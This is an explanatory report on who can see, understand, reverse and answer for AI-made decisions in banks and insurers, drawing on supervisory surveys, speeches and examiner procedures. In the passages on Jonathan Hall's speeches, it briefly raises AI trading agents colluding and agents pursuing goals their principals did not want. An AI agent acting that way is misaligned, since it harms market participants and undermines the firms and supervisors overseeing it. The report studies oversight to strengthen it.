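# Supervisory authority and actual control over AI decisions in regulated financial firms

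## Who has authority over an AI decision in a financial firm, and when is that authority real?

Banks, insurers and trading firms use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a loan, what a customer pays for insurance, which payments to block and when to buy or sell. These firms need a licence, and public authorities called supervisors oversee them for as long as they hold it. This continuing oversight of individual firms is called supervision, while regulation means making the rules. Inside each firm, a board of directors and a chain of managers answer for what the firm does, and their duty is the same whether a clerk or a computer did the work.

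Someone therefore has the right to forbid or reverse each AI decision in a regulated firm, but that right is hard to use. To overturn a loan refusal, a manager has to know about it, find out what was wrong with it, and act before the customer goes elsewhere. The software may decide thousands of applications a day, each within seconds and by a calculation that few people at the firm could follow. Managers have never controlled everything their staff do, and economists had a theory of this problem by the 1990s. AI makes the problem larger and, in a few respects, different.

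### Who has the right to intervene

The United States divides supervision among many bodies. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, the Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and some state-chartered banks, and the states supervise insurers. In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how firms treat customers and behave in markets. The European Central Bank directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, and national authorities supervise most other financial firms in the European Union.

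The supervisors have broadly similar powers. They can require a firm to hand over documents and data. Examiners can visit, interview staff and take a sample of loan files. If they find a weakness, they can tell the board to fix it by a set date. If that fails, or the harm is serious, the supervisor can restrict the firm's business, impose a fine, bar individuals from the industry and, as a last resort, revoke the firm's licence. The UK authorities can also make a firm pay for an outside expert to investigate it and report to them.

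A supervisor has authority over a firm and its methods, but it ordinarily cannot grant somebody a loan. A single decision matters to the supervisor mainly as evidence about those methods.

The FCA considers its powers sufficient for now. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told Parliament's Treasury Committee in October 2026 that the priority was to make full use of existing powers over financial services, competition, consumer protection and money laundering. Rathi saw one possible gap. Tools that give general information about money, without recommending anything to a particular person, fall outside the FCA's remit, and he thought Parliament might eventually have to change what the remit covers. The Committee had earlier accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach to AI. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy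 governor for financial stability, rejected that description in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), telling the Committee's chair that the Bank and the PRA were already acting.

A firm's board approves how much risk the firm will take overall, appoints the top executives and must satisfy itself that the controls work. It decides only the very largest deals itself. The managers of each business, such as the head of consumer lending, choose to deploy a system and own its results. Risk and compliance staff are separate from the business, set limits on it and can usually block a system they think is unsafe. Internal auditors check whether both groups did what they claim to have done, and report to a committee of the board. Bankers call this arrangement the three lines of defence. In Britain, the senior managers regime also makes named individuals answerable for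 defined parts of the firm.

For AI, the important work in the second line is model risk management, in which a firm lists, tests, approves and monitors its models. A model here is a quantitative method that turns data into an estimate, such as a borrower's probability of default. The central step is validation, in which people who did not build the model check that it is sound and works for its purpose.

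Everyone in this structure relies on someone closer to the model, and first-hand knowledge declines as authority increases. The validator reads the developer's documentation and tests the model. The auditor reads the validator's report. A director may see a page or two summarising dozens of models, and the supervisor's examiners begin with what the firm has written down.

### What the systems do

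The most familiar use of AI in finance is in credit, where a lender's model uses an application and a credit history to estimate how likely the borrower is to stop paying. Fraud systems score a card payment while the shopper waits at the till. Money-laundering checks are slower, with software searching past transfers for suspicious patterns and passing them to human investigators. Insurers estimate each customer's likely claims and set the price accordingly. Trading firms use algorithms to choose the moment, size and price of an order, sometimes in a fraction of a second. In customer service, AI answers questions and drafts replies to complaints.

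The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) treats AI in the core decisions of banks and insurers separately from AI in financial markets. This separation makes sense for the question of control, because a lender that discovers a mistaken refusal a week later can still offer the loan, while a trading firm that discovers a bad order a week later has already lost the money and may have moved the price for everyone else.

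The kind of AI also matters. Most credit and fraud systems are predictive models, which estimate one defined quantity. Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review commissioned by the FCA's board, observes that many such systems had well-defined tasks and behaved predictably once in use. Validators can test these models against known outcomes, for example by checking whether about one in twenty of the borrowers given a 5% chance of default did default.

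Generative AI produces text, code or other content, usually with a large general-purpose model. A firm can use the model for many tasks, including some its makers did not anticipate, which makes it much harder to test. Mills lists the difficulties: output can be plausible but wrong, similar questions can get different answers, and a firm may be unable to reconstruct the basis for an answer when it has to show why it treated one customer differently from another.

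An AI agent carries out several steps towards a goal and can act through other software, for example by gathering a customer's documents, updating a record and starting a payment. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, distinguishes three generations of financial AI (algorithmic, machine-learning and agentic) more by how much of the work they automate than by how capable the model is. Earlier systems applied a rule or made a prediction, and a person or another program then acted on the result. An agent does more of the work itself, from reading information to executing an action. Gong expects "bounded autonomy" in the near term, with agents working as supervised assistants or within tight limits. Few firms yet report giving agents broad autonomy.

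Mills complains that sellers now describe old rules-based workflows as "agentic" although these systems make no choices of their own. A board told that a system is agentic should ask what it has permission to do, because a simple program with access to the payment system can do more damage than an advanced one that only writes memos.

### One refused loan

Suppose a woman applies for an £8,000 loan through a British bank's app. This example follows the ordinary steps, with invented figures.

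When someone applies for a loan through a bank's app, much of the decision has already been made. The bank's developers took several years of past loans, chose what should count as failure (say, three missed payments in the first year), and trained a model to estimate the chance of it. Validators tested the model. A credit committee then set the rule, for example to lend below an estimated 5%, refuse above 7%, and send the cases in between to an underwriter, who judges applications individually. At this stage, those with the right to intervene are largely able to do so. The chief risk officer and the board can object, the supervisor can ask to see the whole file, and they have months to do it. But they are judging the method by its average results, before they know anything about this particular applicant.

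When she applies, the bank collects her form, her account history and a record from a credit bureau, which gathers reports of who pays on time. The record is wrong because her phone company reported a missed bill that she had paid. She has the right to demand a correction and the bank has the right to query the entry, but neither knows about the mistake, so whoever entered the phone company's data has decided the outcome of this step.

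The model returns an estimate of 7.2%. If the record had been correct, the estimate would have been 4.1% and the bank would have lent. The head of consumer lending is allowed to disregard any score but isn't looking at this one when the model returns it. How heavily a missed bill counts depends on the old loans in the training data and the developers' choices about what to include, so these have more influence on this decision than the executive whose name is on the policy.

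The rule then refuses the application because the estimate is 0.2 percentage points too high for the case to go to an underwriter. The underwriter has full authority to approve an £8,000 loan, and might well have noticed the odd phone bill in an otherwise spotless file. In effect, the credit committee decided the case a year earlier, when it set the upper limit for referral at 7% instead of 8%.

Software picks the reasons for the refusal letter from a standard list, and a generative system may turn them into a courteous paragraph. Compliance staff approved the template and can change it at any time, but they do not read the letters. The applicant's letter mentions payment history. If she checks her credit record and complains, someone with both the authority and the information to change the result will finally open her file. If she tries another lender instead, the refusal stands. The last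 real opportunity to reverse the decision therefore depends on the applicant, the only participant with no authority in the bank.

An examiner who pulls the applicant's file months later will find an approved model, an approved rule and a correct application of the rule, but nothing to show that the phone company was wrong. The supervisor could still order the bank to widen the underwriter's band or to test the accuracy of bureau data. Either order might help thousands of later applicants, but it would probably come too late for her.

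### Formal and real authority

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole gave economists the standard terms for this situation in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). Formal authority is the right to decide, while real authority is effective control over the decision. In their account, whoever has the information has real authority.

Their model has a superior and a subordinate who must choose among several projects. The projects look alike until somebody studies them, and some would be disastrous. In simplified form, the superior studies them and becomes informed with probability *E*, and then picks the project that suits the superior best. Otherwise the superior has to rely on the subordinate, who has a proposal with probability *e*. The superior accepts it, since choosing blindly would be worse. If neither has learned anything, they do nothing. That gives three outcomes:

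- the superior decides, with probability *E*;
- the subordinate decides, with probability (1 − *E*)*e*;
- nothing happens, with probability (1 − *E*)(1 − *e*).

Throughout, the superior keeps the formal right to overrule. The subordinate's real authority comes entirely from the superior's ignorance.

If the superior is a lending manager who reviews 2% of the system's decisions and understands half of those well enough to disagree with confidence, then *E* = 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. The system always produces an answer, so *e* = 1. The system therefore decides (1 − 0.01) × 1 = 99% of cases, although the manager may lawfully reverse any of them. Even if better explanations let the manager understand every reviewed case perfectly, the system's share would fall only to 98%. Reviewing ten times as many cases with the original level of understanding would reduce it to 90%.

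Whether 99% is alarming depends on a second quantity in the 1997 paper, congruence, which is the chance that the subordinate's preferred choice is also the superior's. If congruence is 95%, the manager gets the preferred result in 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.95 = 95.05% of cases. Over 100,000 applications, about 4,950 are decided wrongly by the manager's own standards, without the manager having made an informed review of any of them. With so little review, the results depend almost entirely on how well the developers built the system.

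The percentage can also understate a manager's control in two ways. First, a lender that sends its largest and most doubtful loans to human reviewers, rather than a random sample, may control a much larger share of the money than of the cases. Second, the credit committee reads hardly any applications but controls all of them through the rule. It has almost no real authority when measured case by case, but a great deal over the policy, provided that it understands how the policy affects applicants near the cutoff.

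Aghion and Tirole also asked what increases a subordinate's real authority. Two of the factors they identified, an overloaded superior and an urgent decision, resemble conditions in automated finance. Mills gives a similar practical warning that human oversight weakens when reviewers have too many cases, lack the right information or trust the output too readily.

In other respects the model fits AI badly, and the trouble starts with the identity of the subordinate.

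If the subordinate is the software, the central trade-off in Aghion and Tirole's 1997 argument no longer applies. In that argument, a superior who looks into everything gains control but discourages the subordinate, who has less reason to study projects when the superior is going to choose anyway. A bank can check ten times as many of a credit model's decisions without making the model's work any worse, which removes one good argument for leaving it alone. The bank also loses some tools, since it cannot motivate software with a bonus or the threat of dismissal.

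If the developer is treated as the subordinate, the subordinate again has incentives, but the developer made general choices a year ago and knows nothing about the woman with the phone bill. Nobody else in the bank knows about her either. In the 1997 model, nothing happens when neither party is informed, whereas the bank still sends a letter. The theory therefore doesn't cover decisions that take effect without anyone knowing about the case, which are probably the most common kind in automated lending. A firm can approximate the model's outcome by making the software refer doubtful cases to a person, as the underwriter's band does, but this works only when the software's own estimate shows that the case is doubtful.

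For a supervisor, the subordinate is the firm. The theory fits this relationship fairly well because a bank has its own interests, knows more than its examiners and responds to penalties. Regulators also treat the firm as responsible in law. In October 2026, four UK regulators, including the FCA, issued a joint statement on personal AI agents, which act for individual users. According to Legal 500, they wrote that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it. This makes the organisation answerable for the decision but leaves open who inside it could have changed that decision.

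A chain of superiors and subordinates runs from the supervisor to a piece of software. The 1997 model describes each relationship between people better than it describes the chain as a whole. Gaps in understanding also accumulate along the way, because a supervisor who learns about a system only from a manager who understands half of it will understand at most half.

Jonathan Hall, an outgoing external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the financial system as a whole, compared the use of AI agents with delegation in a speech published on 11 November 2026. According to Legal 500's summary, Hall worked through three case studies and granted that AI agents may bring a "new age of delegation". But Hall argued that delegation from a principal to an agent, who acts on the principal's behalf, is old, and so is the risk that the agent pursues something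 the principal did not want. Hall emphasised governance, transparency, accountability and compliance with existing rules, and did not ask for new regulations. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports Hall's warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten liquidity, the ready presence of buyers and sellers.

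Barings, a London merchant bank, collapsed in 1995 because one trader in Singapore, Nick Leeson, ran up losses that head office did not see. His superiors had every formal right to stop the trading, but he also controlled the back office that recorded the trades, and so controlled what they knew. No algorithm was involved, and much of the remedy was organisational, separating the people who trade from the people who keep the books.

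Trading desks also show that a firm can control a trader without knowing how the trader thinks. A bank sets a loss limit, watches the trader's positions and closes them if the limit is breached. Hall (2024) had earlier called for similar controls on trading algorithms in *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech at the University of Exeter on whether firms' use of AI models could harm financial stability. The controls were internal stop limits, external human oversight and a kill switch. Hall also said that managers must understand an algorithm at more than a superficial level, and that "the buck stops with the manager". If a firm chooses a highly complex engine over a simpler one and the difference between them causes a problem, the manager is responsible for that difference. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* quotes the passage on responsibility. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Hall was telling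 managers to raise *E* or use something simpler.

Breeden is less sure than Hall that existing frameworks can accommodate AI agents. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech to the European Central Bank's forum at Sintra in June 2026, discusses agents in markets, payments and cyber risk. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England warns AI agents could need new rules* quotes Breeden as saying that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", that a human check on every agent action is unlikely to be realistic, and that "more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks may be needed". The disagreement with Hall is smaller than it looks, since both want better governance and Breeden says only "may". But Hall treats the agent as a new employee in an existing structure, while Breeden sees that structure as designed on the assumption that a person would be there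 to look.

Breeden seems to have the stronger argument on that point. The remedies for problems with ordinary delegation work partly because human subordinates are slow, few and afraid of losing their jobs. Software has none of these traits, though the managers who deploy it do at least fear losing their jobs.

### The four parts of reach

A superior needs more than information to control a decision. A manager may understand that a trade is wrong but have no time to stop it. In this report, someone with formal authority has "reach" over a decision if they can see it, learn why it was made, change or stop it in time, and hold someone to account for it.

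Seeing a decision means knowing that it happened and who instructed it. The underwriter in the loan case could not see the refusal because the rule made it bypass the queue. When an AI agent acts, it may be unclear who instructed it. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned in November 2026 that a bank may be unable to confirm whether an agent trying to act in a customer's account has the customer's permission (CNA, *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*).

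Learning why a decision was made means finding the grounds that produced it, in enough detail to judge whether they were good ones. "Payment history" is a true account of the refusal, but it is not detailed enough to expose the phone company's error. Barr also said that AI developers struggle to make their models "well controlled, numerically and legally precise, explainable, and replicable". Replicability matters as much as explainability, because if the same input gives a different output tomorrow, an investigator cannot rerun the decision to study it.

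Whether anyone can change a decision in time depends on how quickly it takes effect and how easily it can be undone. A firm has days or weeks to reverse a loan refusal, but may have only minutes to reverse a payment to a fraudster. With AI agents, more work happens before anyone checks it. Mills cites measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, of the length of software tasks that leading models could complete about half the time. Measured by how long they would take a person, these tasks grew from roughly four minutes in March 2024 to twelve hours by February 2026. Whoever reviews the result of a twelve-hour task has many intermediate choices to check, any of which may already have taken effect.

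Holding someone to account requires a person or firm whose duty covered the decision, and evidence of what they did about it. Accountability can remain when the other three parts have failed. The supervisor can fine a bank for a system that nobody in the bank understood. The fine may make the next system better, but it doesn't change the decision already made.

A firm can have some of the four without the others, in almost any combination. For example, a kill switch can stop a trading algorithm without explaining it, and a perfect log can show and explain everything but arrive a day too late. So saying that a firm keeps "a human in the loop" conveys very little unless we also know what the human can see and how long they have to act.

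The Mills review describes a finer scale of five human roles, adapted from Feng and colleagues' *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). The roles range from using AI as a tool to watching it work. The last column below applies each role to the £8,000 loan.

| Human role | Division of work | Example from Mills | The same role in the loan case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | AI helps on demand | Summarises product terms | The underwriter asks for a summary of the file and decides |
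| Collaborator | Human and AI plan and act together | Compares savings products with the user's input | The underwriter and the system work through income and debts together |
| Consultant | AI leads, the human gives guidance | Builds a plan for switching products and asks for preferences | The system works up the case and asks the underwriter about doubtful points |
| Approver | AI prepares or starts actions, the human authorises key steps | Prepares an application or transfer | The system drafts a refusal and the underwriter signs it |
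| Observer | AI acts within limits, the human monitors | Carries out approved actions and keeps a log | The system refuses, and a manager watches the weekly refusal rate |

Of the five roles, the consultant's is the least clearly defined. In the review's executive summary, the AI recommends and the human decides, but in its diagram of the same role, the AI leads and the human gives guidance. The human's real authority differs between the two versions, and a firm that describes its underwriters as consultants could mean either.

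The approver role may be less safe than it looks. Nothing happens without the approver's signature, so their formal authority is complete. But an approver who signs without understanding the proposal is the uninformed superior of the 1997 model, and the proposal goes through. A firm can also give up case-by-case control without using any AI agents. The bank in the loan case made its manager an observer, the role at the far end of the scale, with only a predictive model and two cut-off lines.

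Mills expects firms to sort tasks by risk, so not every use will reach the end of the scale. Firms would automate more where the work is routine and easy to reverse, and apply stronger controls where an action is high in value or matters to what a customer receives. A person might approve an action beforehand, supervise the work as it runs, or review only exceptions. The £8,000 refusal is hard to sort because the bank will regard it as routine, small and reversible, while for the applicant it may be the largest financial decision of her year.

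## How much do financial firms leave to AI, and who understands it?

The bank in the loan example is fictional, and real firms may leave more or less to software than it does. The Bank of England and the FCA have surveyed firms in Britain about AI four times since 2019. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October, reports the latest results. Of the 196 firms that replied, 105 completed the full survey, and most of the detailed findings are based on their answers. Taking part was voluntary, as the law firm Burges Salmon pointed out when the survey opened, so firms with something to report about AI were probably more likely to reply.

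Of the 196 firms, 86% used AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. Some of the latest rise may come from a change in who answered. Legal 500 cautions that the mix of firms and the scope of the questions changed after 2024, when 118 firms replied. It also cautions that the results describe the participants, not the whole sector.

### What firms let the software do

Four in five of the full respondents had already deployed AI agents, and another 14% planned to do so within a year. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) breaks this down by how much the agents are allowed to do. The rows overlap because one firm can run several kinds of agent.

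| What the agents may do | Share of full respondents | Approximate number of firms | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support a decision | 80% | 84 | Make the decision and carry it out |
| Act within predefined rules | 46% | 48 | Set the rules beforehand |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% | 23 | Approve certain actions |
| Start and carry out actions with broad autonomy | 2% | 2 | Little in real time |

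Most of these agents help staff with office work or write code. Only 16% of firms used them for automated messages to customers, or 34% counting plans for the coming year. No more than 9% let agents execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, or planned to. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese account of the survey and of a Financial Times story about it, lists JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the firms that do not let AI decide trades by itself. This restriction presumably applies to decisions to buy or sell, but not to the firms' existing execution algorithms.

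Firms elsewhere report less use of agents. Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission surveyed 20 large institutions in July and August 2026. According to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查*, 30% used agents in their business and another 25% were piloting them. But 90% had connected AI tools to their internal systems.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) draws on a much broader survey, which covered 151 jurisdictions between October 2025 and January 2026. The respondents were 352 financial firms, 146 companies that sell AI to them and 130 central banks and other authorities. Of the financial firms, 81% were adopting AI in some form and 52% were adopting agents, though more than half of those adopting agents were still at the pilot stage. The sample looks very different from the British one, as over half of the firms were based in emerging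 or developing economies and 37% had no more than about 50 employees.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, reported in June 2026 that 62% of the financial firms in its survey had deployed AI agents and that 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That is about 58% of all the financial firms surveyed, which seems to contradict the British figure of 2%.

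Much of the difference may come from what counts as "autonomy". If every agent that can carry out an action counts as autonomous, the British share rises from 2% to between 46% and 70%, depending on how far the lower three rows of the table overlap. The Alliance's 58% falls inside that range. The 2% and 58% figures might therefore describe much the same practice, but the two surveys questioned different firms and may have used different definitions, so the match could be a coincidence.

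The agent figures also leave out predictive models like the one behind the refused £8,000 loan. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) covered automated decisions across all types of AI use. Firms reported some degree of automated decision-making in 55% of uses, and fully autonomous decision-making in 2%. The 2% reported in 2026 is a share of firms rather than uses, so the matching figures don't show that autonomy stayed the same over those two years.

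For its report *Beware the gap* (2024), the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which supervises how Australian financial firms treat customers, analysed 624 uses of AI that affected consumers. These were in operation or under development at 23 licensed firms in December 2023, and ASIC staff met 12 of the firms to discuss them. ASIC judged the firms mostly cautious, with AI generally assisting people instead of making autonomous decisions. Most systems in use relied on old and well-understood techniques. Generative AI made up 5% of the uses in operation but 22% of those in development.

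ASIC nevertheless recorded automated decisions that took effect without human intervention, within limits that people had set. One example was a credit score that had to meet a fixed threshold. The bank in the loan example works this way and would easily count as one of ASIC's cautious firms.

Percentages of firms also don't show how concentrated AI use is. In the 2026 British survey, the ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 43% of all the systems and 62% of those that firms rated highly material, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The published percentage for broadly autonomous agents would be the same whether the two firms that have them were small brokers or global banks.

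### Who understands the systems

Firms say they understand their own AI systems far better than third-party ones. In the 2026 survey, 77% relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had developed themselves, compared with 24% for third-party systems. For third-party systems that firms rated highly material, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and the contract. Firms rate materiality themselves, and in the 2024 survey the rating reflected factors such as how many customers or how much money a system affected and how much it mattered to the firm's decisions and finances. Firms also assessed their own understanding, and nobody tested their staff to check it.

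Suppliers now provide more of the systems that matter most. Third-party systems made up 53% of the highly material ones in 2026, compared with 35% in 2024. A rough calculation gives an idea of the effect. Suppose that firms deeply understood 77% of the highly material systems they built and 24% of those they bought, in both years. The overall share that they deeply understood would then have fallen from

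0.65 × 77% + 0.35 × 24% ≈ 58%

to

0.47 × 77% + 0.53 × 24% ≈ 49%,

simply because they bought more of them. The survey's percentages count firms and not systems, so the two levels mean little. But unless firms have become much better at understanding what they buy, the direction is hard to avoid. Many can't easily do so, and 34% of respondents named limited transparency as a constraint on using third-party AI.

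In the 2024 survey, 46% of firms that used AI or planned to reported only a partial understanding of their AI technologies, and 34% reported a complete one. The Bank of England attributed the partial understanding largely to third-party models. The 2024 question was blunter than the later one, and the two differ too much to show whether understanding has improved. In 2024, 81% of the firms using AI had some technical method for explaining what their models did, so some firms evidently had such a method without feeling that they completely understood their systems.

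One of the firms in ASIC's review used an AI model, built on a third-party platform, to score the risk that borrowers would default. A low score could mean a smaller loan or none. About ten months after launch, an internal report to a senior committee said that staff had developed the model with "limited understanding" of the platform, that critical documentation was missing and that the firm had no proper process for monitoring the model. The report called the model a "black box with no ability to explain the variables in the scorecard". It also said the model was stable, but that the firm had little ability to check this.

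The firm had the authority to switch the model off that day. It kept using the model to score applicants for several more months, then replaced it with a simpler one that it could explain. The committee could see that the system was making decisions but could not learn why, and it had no better replacement ready. At some of the other firms, ASIC could not even find out what type of model was in use, because a supplier had built it and the firm did not know.

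Some bankers and insurers think firms should stop trying to trace how a model's inputs lead to its outputs. The Bank of England held three roundtables with regulated firms in late 2025, and its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants argued models have become too complex for validators to rely on this method. They wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. That is a reasonable position for a firm that watches its systems closely once they are running.

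### Checks before and after launch

Only about half of the full respondents in Britain reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews of their systems, but 94% had firm-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, and 84% had a central forum for AI governance or model risk. Human approval, review before launch and checks on suppliers were also widespread. This contrast may not hold equally for every kind of control, because Legal 500 describes it more narrowly than Lewis Silkin does, comparing controls on data risks before launch with monitoring afterwards.

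The timing of checks matters a good deal for individual decisions. In the loan example, no validator could have caught the phone company's mistake before launch, because the company had not yet made it. A firm finds errors like that by examining live decisions, but firms report those checks least often.

A firm can also write its policy too late. In October 2026, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice from its contact with firms. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding who governed them. When risks appeared, staff had no clear way to raise concerns or challenge decisions, and governance added afterwards left gaps in accountability. A later survey could still have counted all of these firms as having a policy.

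ASIC had found the same lag in Australia. About half of the 23 firms it reviewed had updated their risk management policies or procedures for AI, and none appeared to have set up specific arrangements for customers to contest an AI decision. ASIC expected any gap between AI use and governance to widen, since governance changes slowly.

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) reviewed a group of large banks, insurers and pension trustees in late 2025. On 30 April 2026 it wrote to the whole industry, warning that governance, risk management, assurance and operational resilience were not keeping pace with AI adoption (APRA, 2026). The Australian's *Fast and Furious* (2026) reported APRA's finding that boards relied too heavily on suppliers' presentations. *APRA's AI letter* (Nixon, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) explains that APRA had, for the first time, published expectations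 of boards and accountable executives specifically about AI, and could take enforcement action if they were not met.

The two Australian reviews covered different firms, so comparing them doesn't show a trend. But APRA chose large institutions, which can best afford specialists, and still found them behind.

In the Cambridge survey, 40% of firms described their adoption of AI as advanced, twice the share of authorities. Nearly half of the authorities were still exploring AI or had not engaged with it. An authority does not need to use AI to supervise it, but staff who have never worked with these systems may find it harder to question a firm that has.

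Firms and authorities also have different priorities for AI. While 79% of authorities rated explainability as critical or important to their objectives, half of the firms had adopted methods for it and 37% worried about the lack of it as an operational risk. About two-thirds of the firms were not monitoring their AI for bias. The most common view among authorities, held by 38%, was that the regulated firm is primarily responsible for AI. Only 18% of firms agreed, and a larger share preferred to decide responsibility case by case.

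### Is the gap small, or only hard to see?

At face value, the low figures for autonomy are reassuring. British and Australian authorities asked different firms different questions, and both found that people keep control of most important decisions. Managers have good reason to be careful because they are accountable for the results. It also matters less that few people understand how an agent works if it only drafts memos or suggests code.

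Nearly all of this evidence relies on firms' descriptions of themselves. ASIC asked its 23 firms whether their models ran with a "human in the loop", and most said that most of their models did. When ASIC looked at the arrangements, it found that firms used the phrase for very different roles. In some cases, a person made each decision with the model's output available. In others, people saw only the exceptions, had helped to train the model, or tested it from time to time.

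The bank in the loan example could truthfully give the same answer because an underwriter reviews its borderline applications, even though no human was involved in its decision to refuse the woman a loan.

"Decision support" is nearly as vague, because it describes who is supposed to decide. A firm whose staff accept almost every recommendation without studying it will still report decision support. A high acceptance rate would not prove that staff are failing to review recommendations, since they ought to agree with a good system. To tell whether they are exercising judgment, someone has to observe what they do when the system is wrong.

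ASIC also found firms that recognised the risk of a wrong output but noted that the customer could contest it or staff could override it. These firms had not considered that a customer might give up, perhaps without knowing that AI was involved.

In the Cambridge survey, 55% of firms named the loss of human oversight as a leading risk, compared with 42% of authorities. Firms work more closely with the systems, so their greater concern deserves some weight, although it may partly reflect what they have read about AI agents.

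The low figures are probably accurate for agents, but they are a poor guide to the gap as a whole. A firm can also lose control of decisions made with much older kinds of system, such as a credit model bought from a vendor that a committee approved once and few people have checked since. The figures on understanding and monitoring are more relevant to that problem, and they are much worse.

The agent figures may not stay low for long either. The FCA's *Mills Review* describes firms as already moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. The 46% of British respondents whose agents act within set rules may be able to give those agents more autonomy without new technology, just by loosening the rules.

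## What do bank examiners see when they examine an AI system?

Bank examiners are the supervisor's own staff, who regularly check a bank's finances, controls and management. They can ask for the bank's files, whereas authorities that survey firms about AI mostly have to take the answers on trust. *OCC Bulletins And Proposed Rules Provide Relief For Community Banks* (Wellman, 2025) reports that US law requires the OCC to examine each national bank on site, generally every 12 months, or every 18 months for certain small banks with plenty of capital.

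Most of what examiners read about an AI system describes how the bank built, approved and monitors it, and they see very few of its decisions. The American agencies publish many of their instructions to examiners, so a reader can follow an examination step by step and see where it leaves out individual decisions.

### From the inventory to the findings

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2021) is a booklet from its handbook for examiners. *Model Risk Management* (2025) is a list of 36 procedures from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks. Both rely on guidance that the agencies replaced in April 2026, when the OCC also withdrew its booklet. They still give a good idea of what an examiner finds in a bank, because the new guidance also describes an inventory, validation and monitoring.

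Suppose the bank that refused the £8,000 loan were an American national bank. Its examiners would start with documents other people had written: the last examination's findings, internal audit reports, board minutes and a list of problems the bank had not yet fixed. They would ask managers what had changed since the last visit. If the models looked difficult, they could call in specialists from the OCC's economics department.

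Examiners next review the inventory, the bank's list of its models. Each entry includes details such as the model's purpose, owner, inputs, restrictions on use and last validation date. Examiners look for models that the bank uses but has not listed, because an unlisted model may also have missed every later check. The credit model would be listed with a recent validation date.

The bank gives each model a risk rating, which affects how thoroughly it tests the model. Examiners judge whether the method behind these ratings makes sense. Under the 2021 booklet, they also rated the quantity of risk in the bank's overall use of models as low, moderate or high, and the quality of its model risk management as strong, satisfactory, insufficient or weak.

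Examiners then choose a sample of models and read the developers' documentation, which covers the theory, training data, choice of variables and tests. FDIC examiners check whether a model's coefficients, the weights on its inputs, point in a sensible direction. More missed payments, for instance, should raise the estimated chance of default. This check works well for a simple scorecard, but a large machine-learning model may have no single weight that is informative, so the bank has to rely on explanation methods that have their own limits.

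When examiners review the validation report, they ask whether the validators were qualified and independent, and whether anyone pressed them to pass the model. The FDIC suggests reading the validators' CVs. It also tells examiners to find out whether the bank still uses any model that failed validation, and to consider whether their own review has found a critical problem that the validators missed. Finding such a problem requires real technical knowledge.

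Monitoring reports come closer to the decisions, but show them only in aggregate. A typical report compares the defaults that a credit model predicted with those that happened. Because the bank only learns how a loan turned out if it made the loan, the data show borrowers who defaulted as possible mistakes but can't show which applicants the bank wrongly refused.

None of the FDIC's 36 procedures involves opening a customer's file and judging whether the model assessed that customer correctly. In the closest one, examiners check whether a model's results are reasonable, and the example given is the bank's total holdings of repossessed property in a bad economy. Examiners do read individual files, but usually in other parts of the examination, to see whether the bank obeyed a consumer law or followed its lending policy, and the woman's file would pass the policy check.

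Finally, the examiners discuss their findings with management and write them up. If a weakness is serious enough, they issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal notice that the bank must address it. A notice about a credit model would probably concern an overdue validation, documentation that lacks detail or a missing monitoring report.

There is a good case for working this way, since correcting a flawed method may help far more people than correcting a single refusal. But the examiner's view of the decisions then depends on how well the bank's own checks work. Examiners could rely less on those checks by reading more files, though they would have to read a surprisingly large number.

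### How many files would be enough?

If a share *p* of decisions is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* files contains at least one of the errors is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With one wrong decision in a thousand and a sample of 200 files, that is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

About four times in five, the examiner would find no wrong decisions, even though a bank that decides a million applications a year would make 1,000 of them.

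The OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* (2020) gives examiners the same calculation in reverse. They choose a confidence level *C* and the highest error rate they are prepared to tolerate, *p*, and the formula gives the number of files:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*).

For 95% confidence and a tolerance of 0.1%, the answer is 2,995.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Chance that 200 random files include an error | Files needed for a 95% chance of including one |
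|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 87% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 18% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 2% | 29,956 |

The OCC's table stops at a tolerance of 1%, and examiners who want a lower one have to consult its economists. An examiner who reads 299 random files and finds no errors can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the decisions are wrong. At the bank with a million applications, nearly 10,000 decisions could still be wrong.

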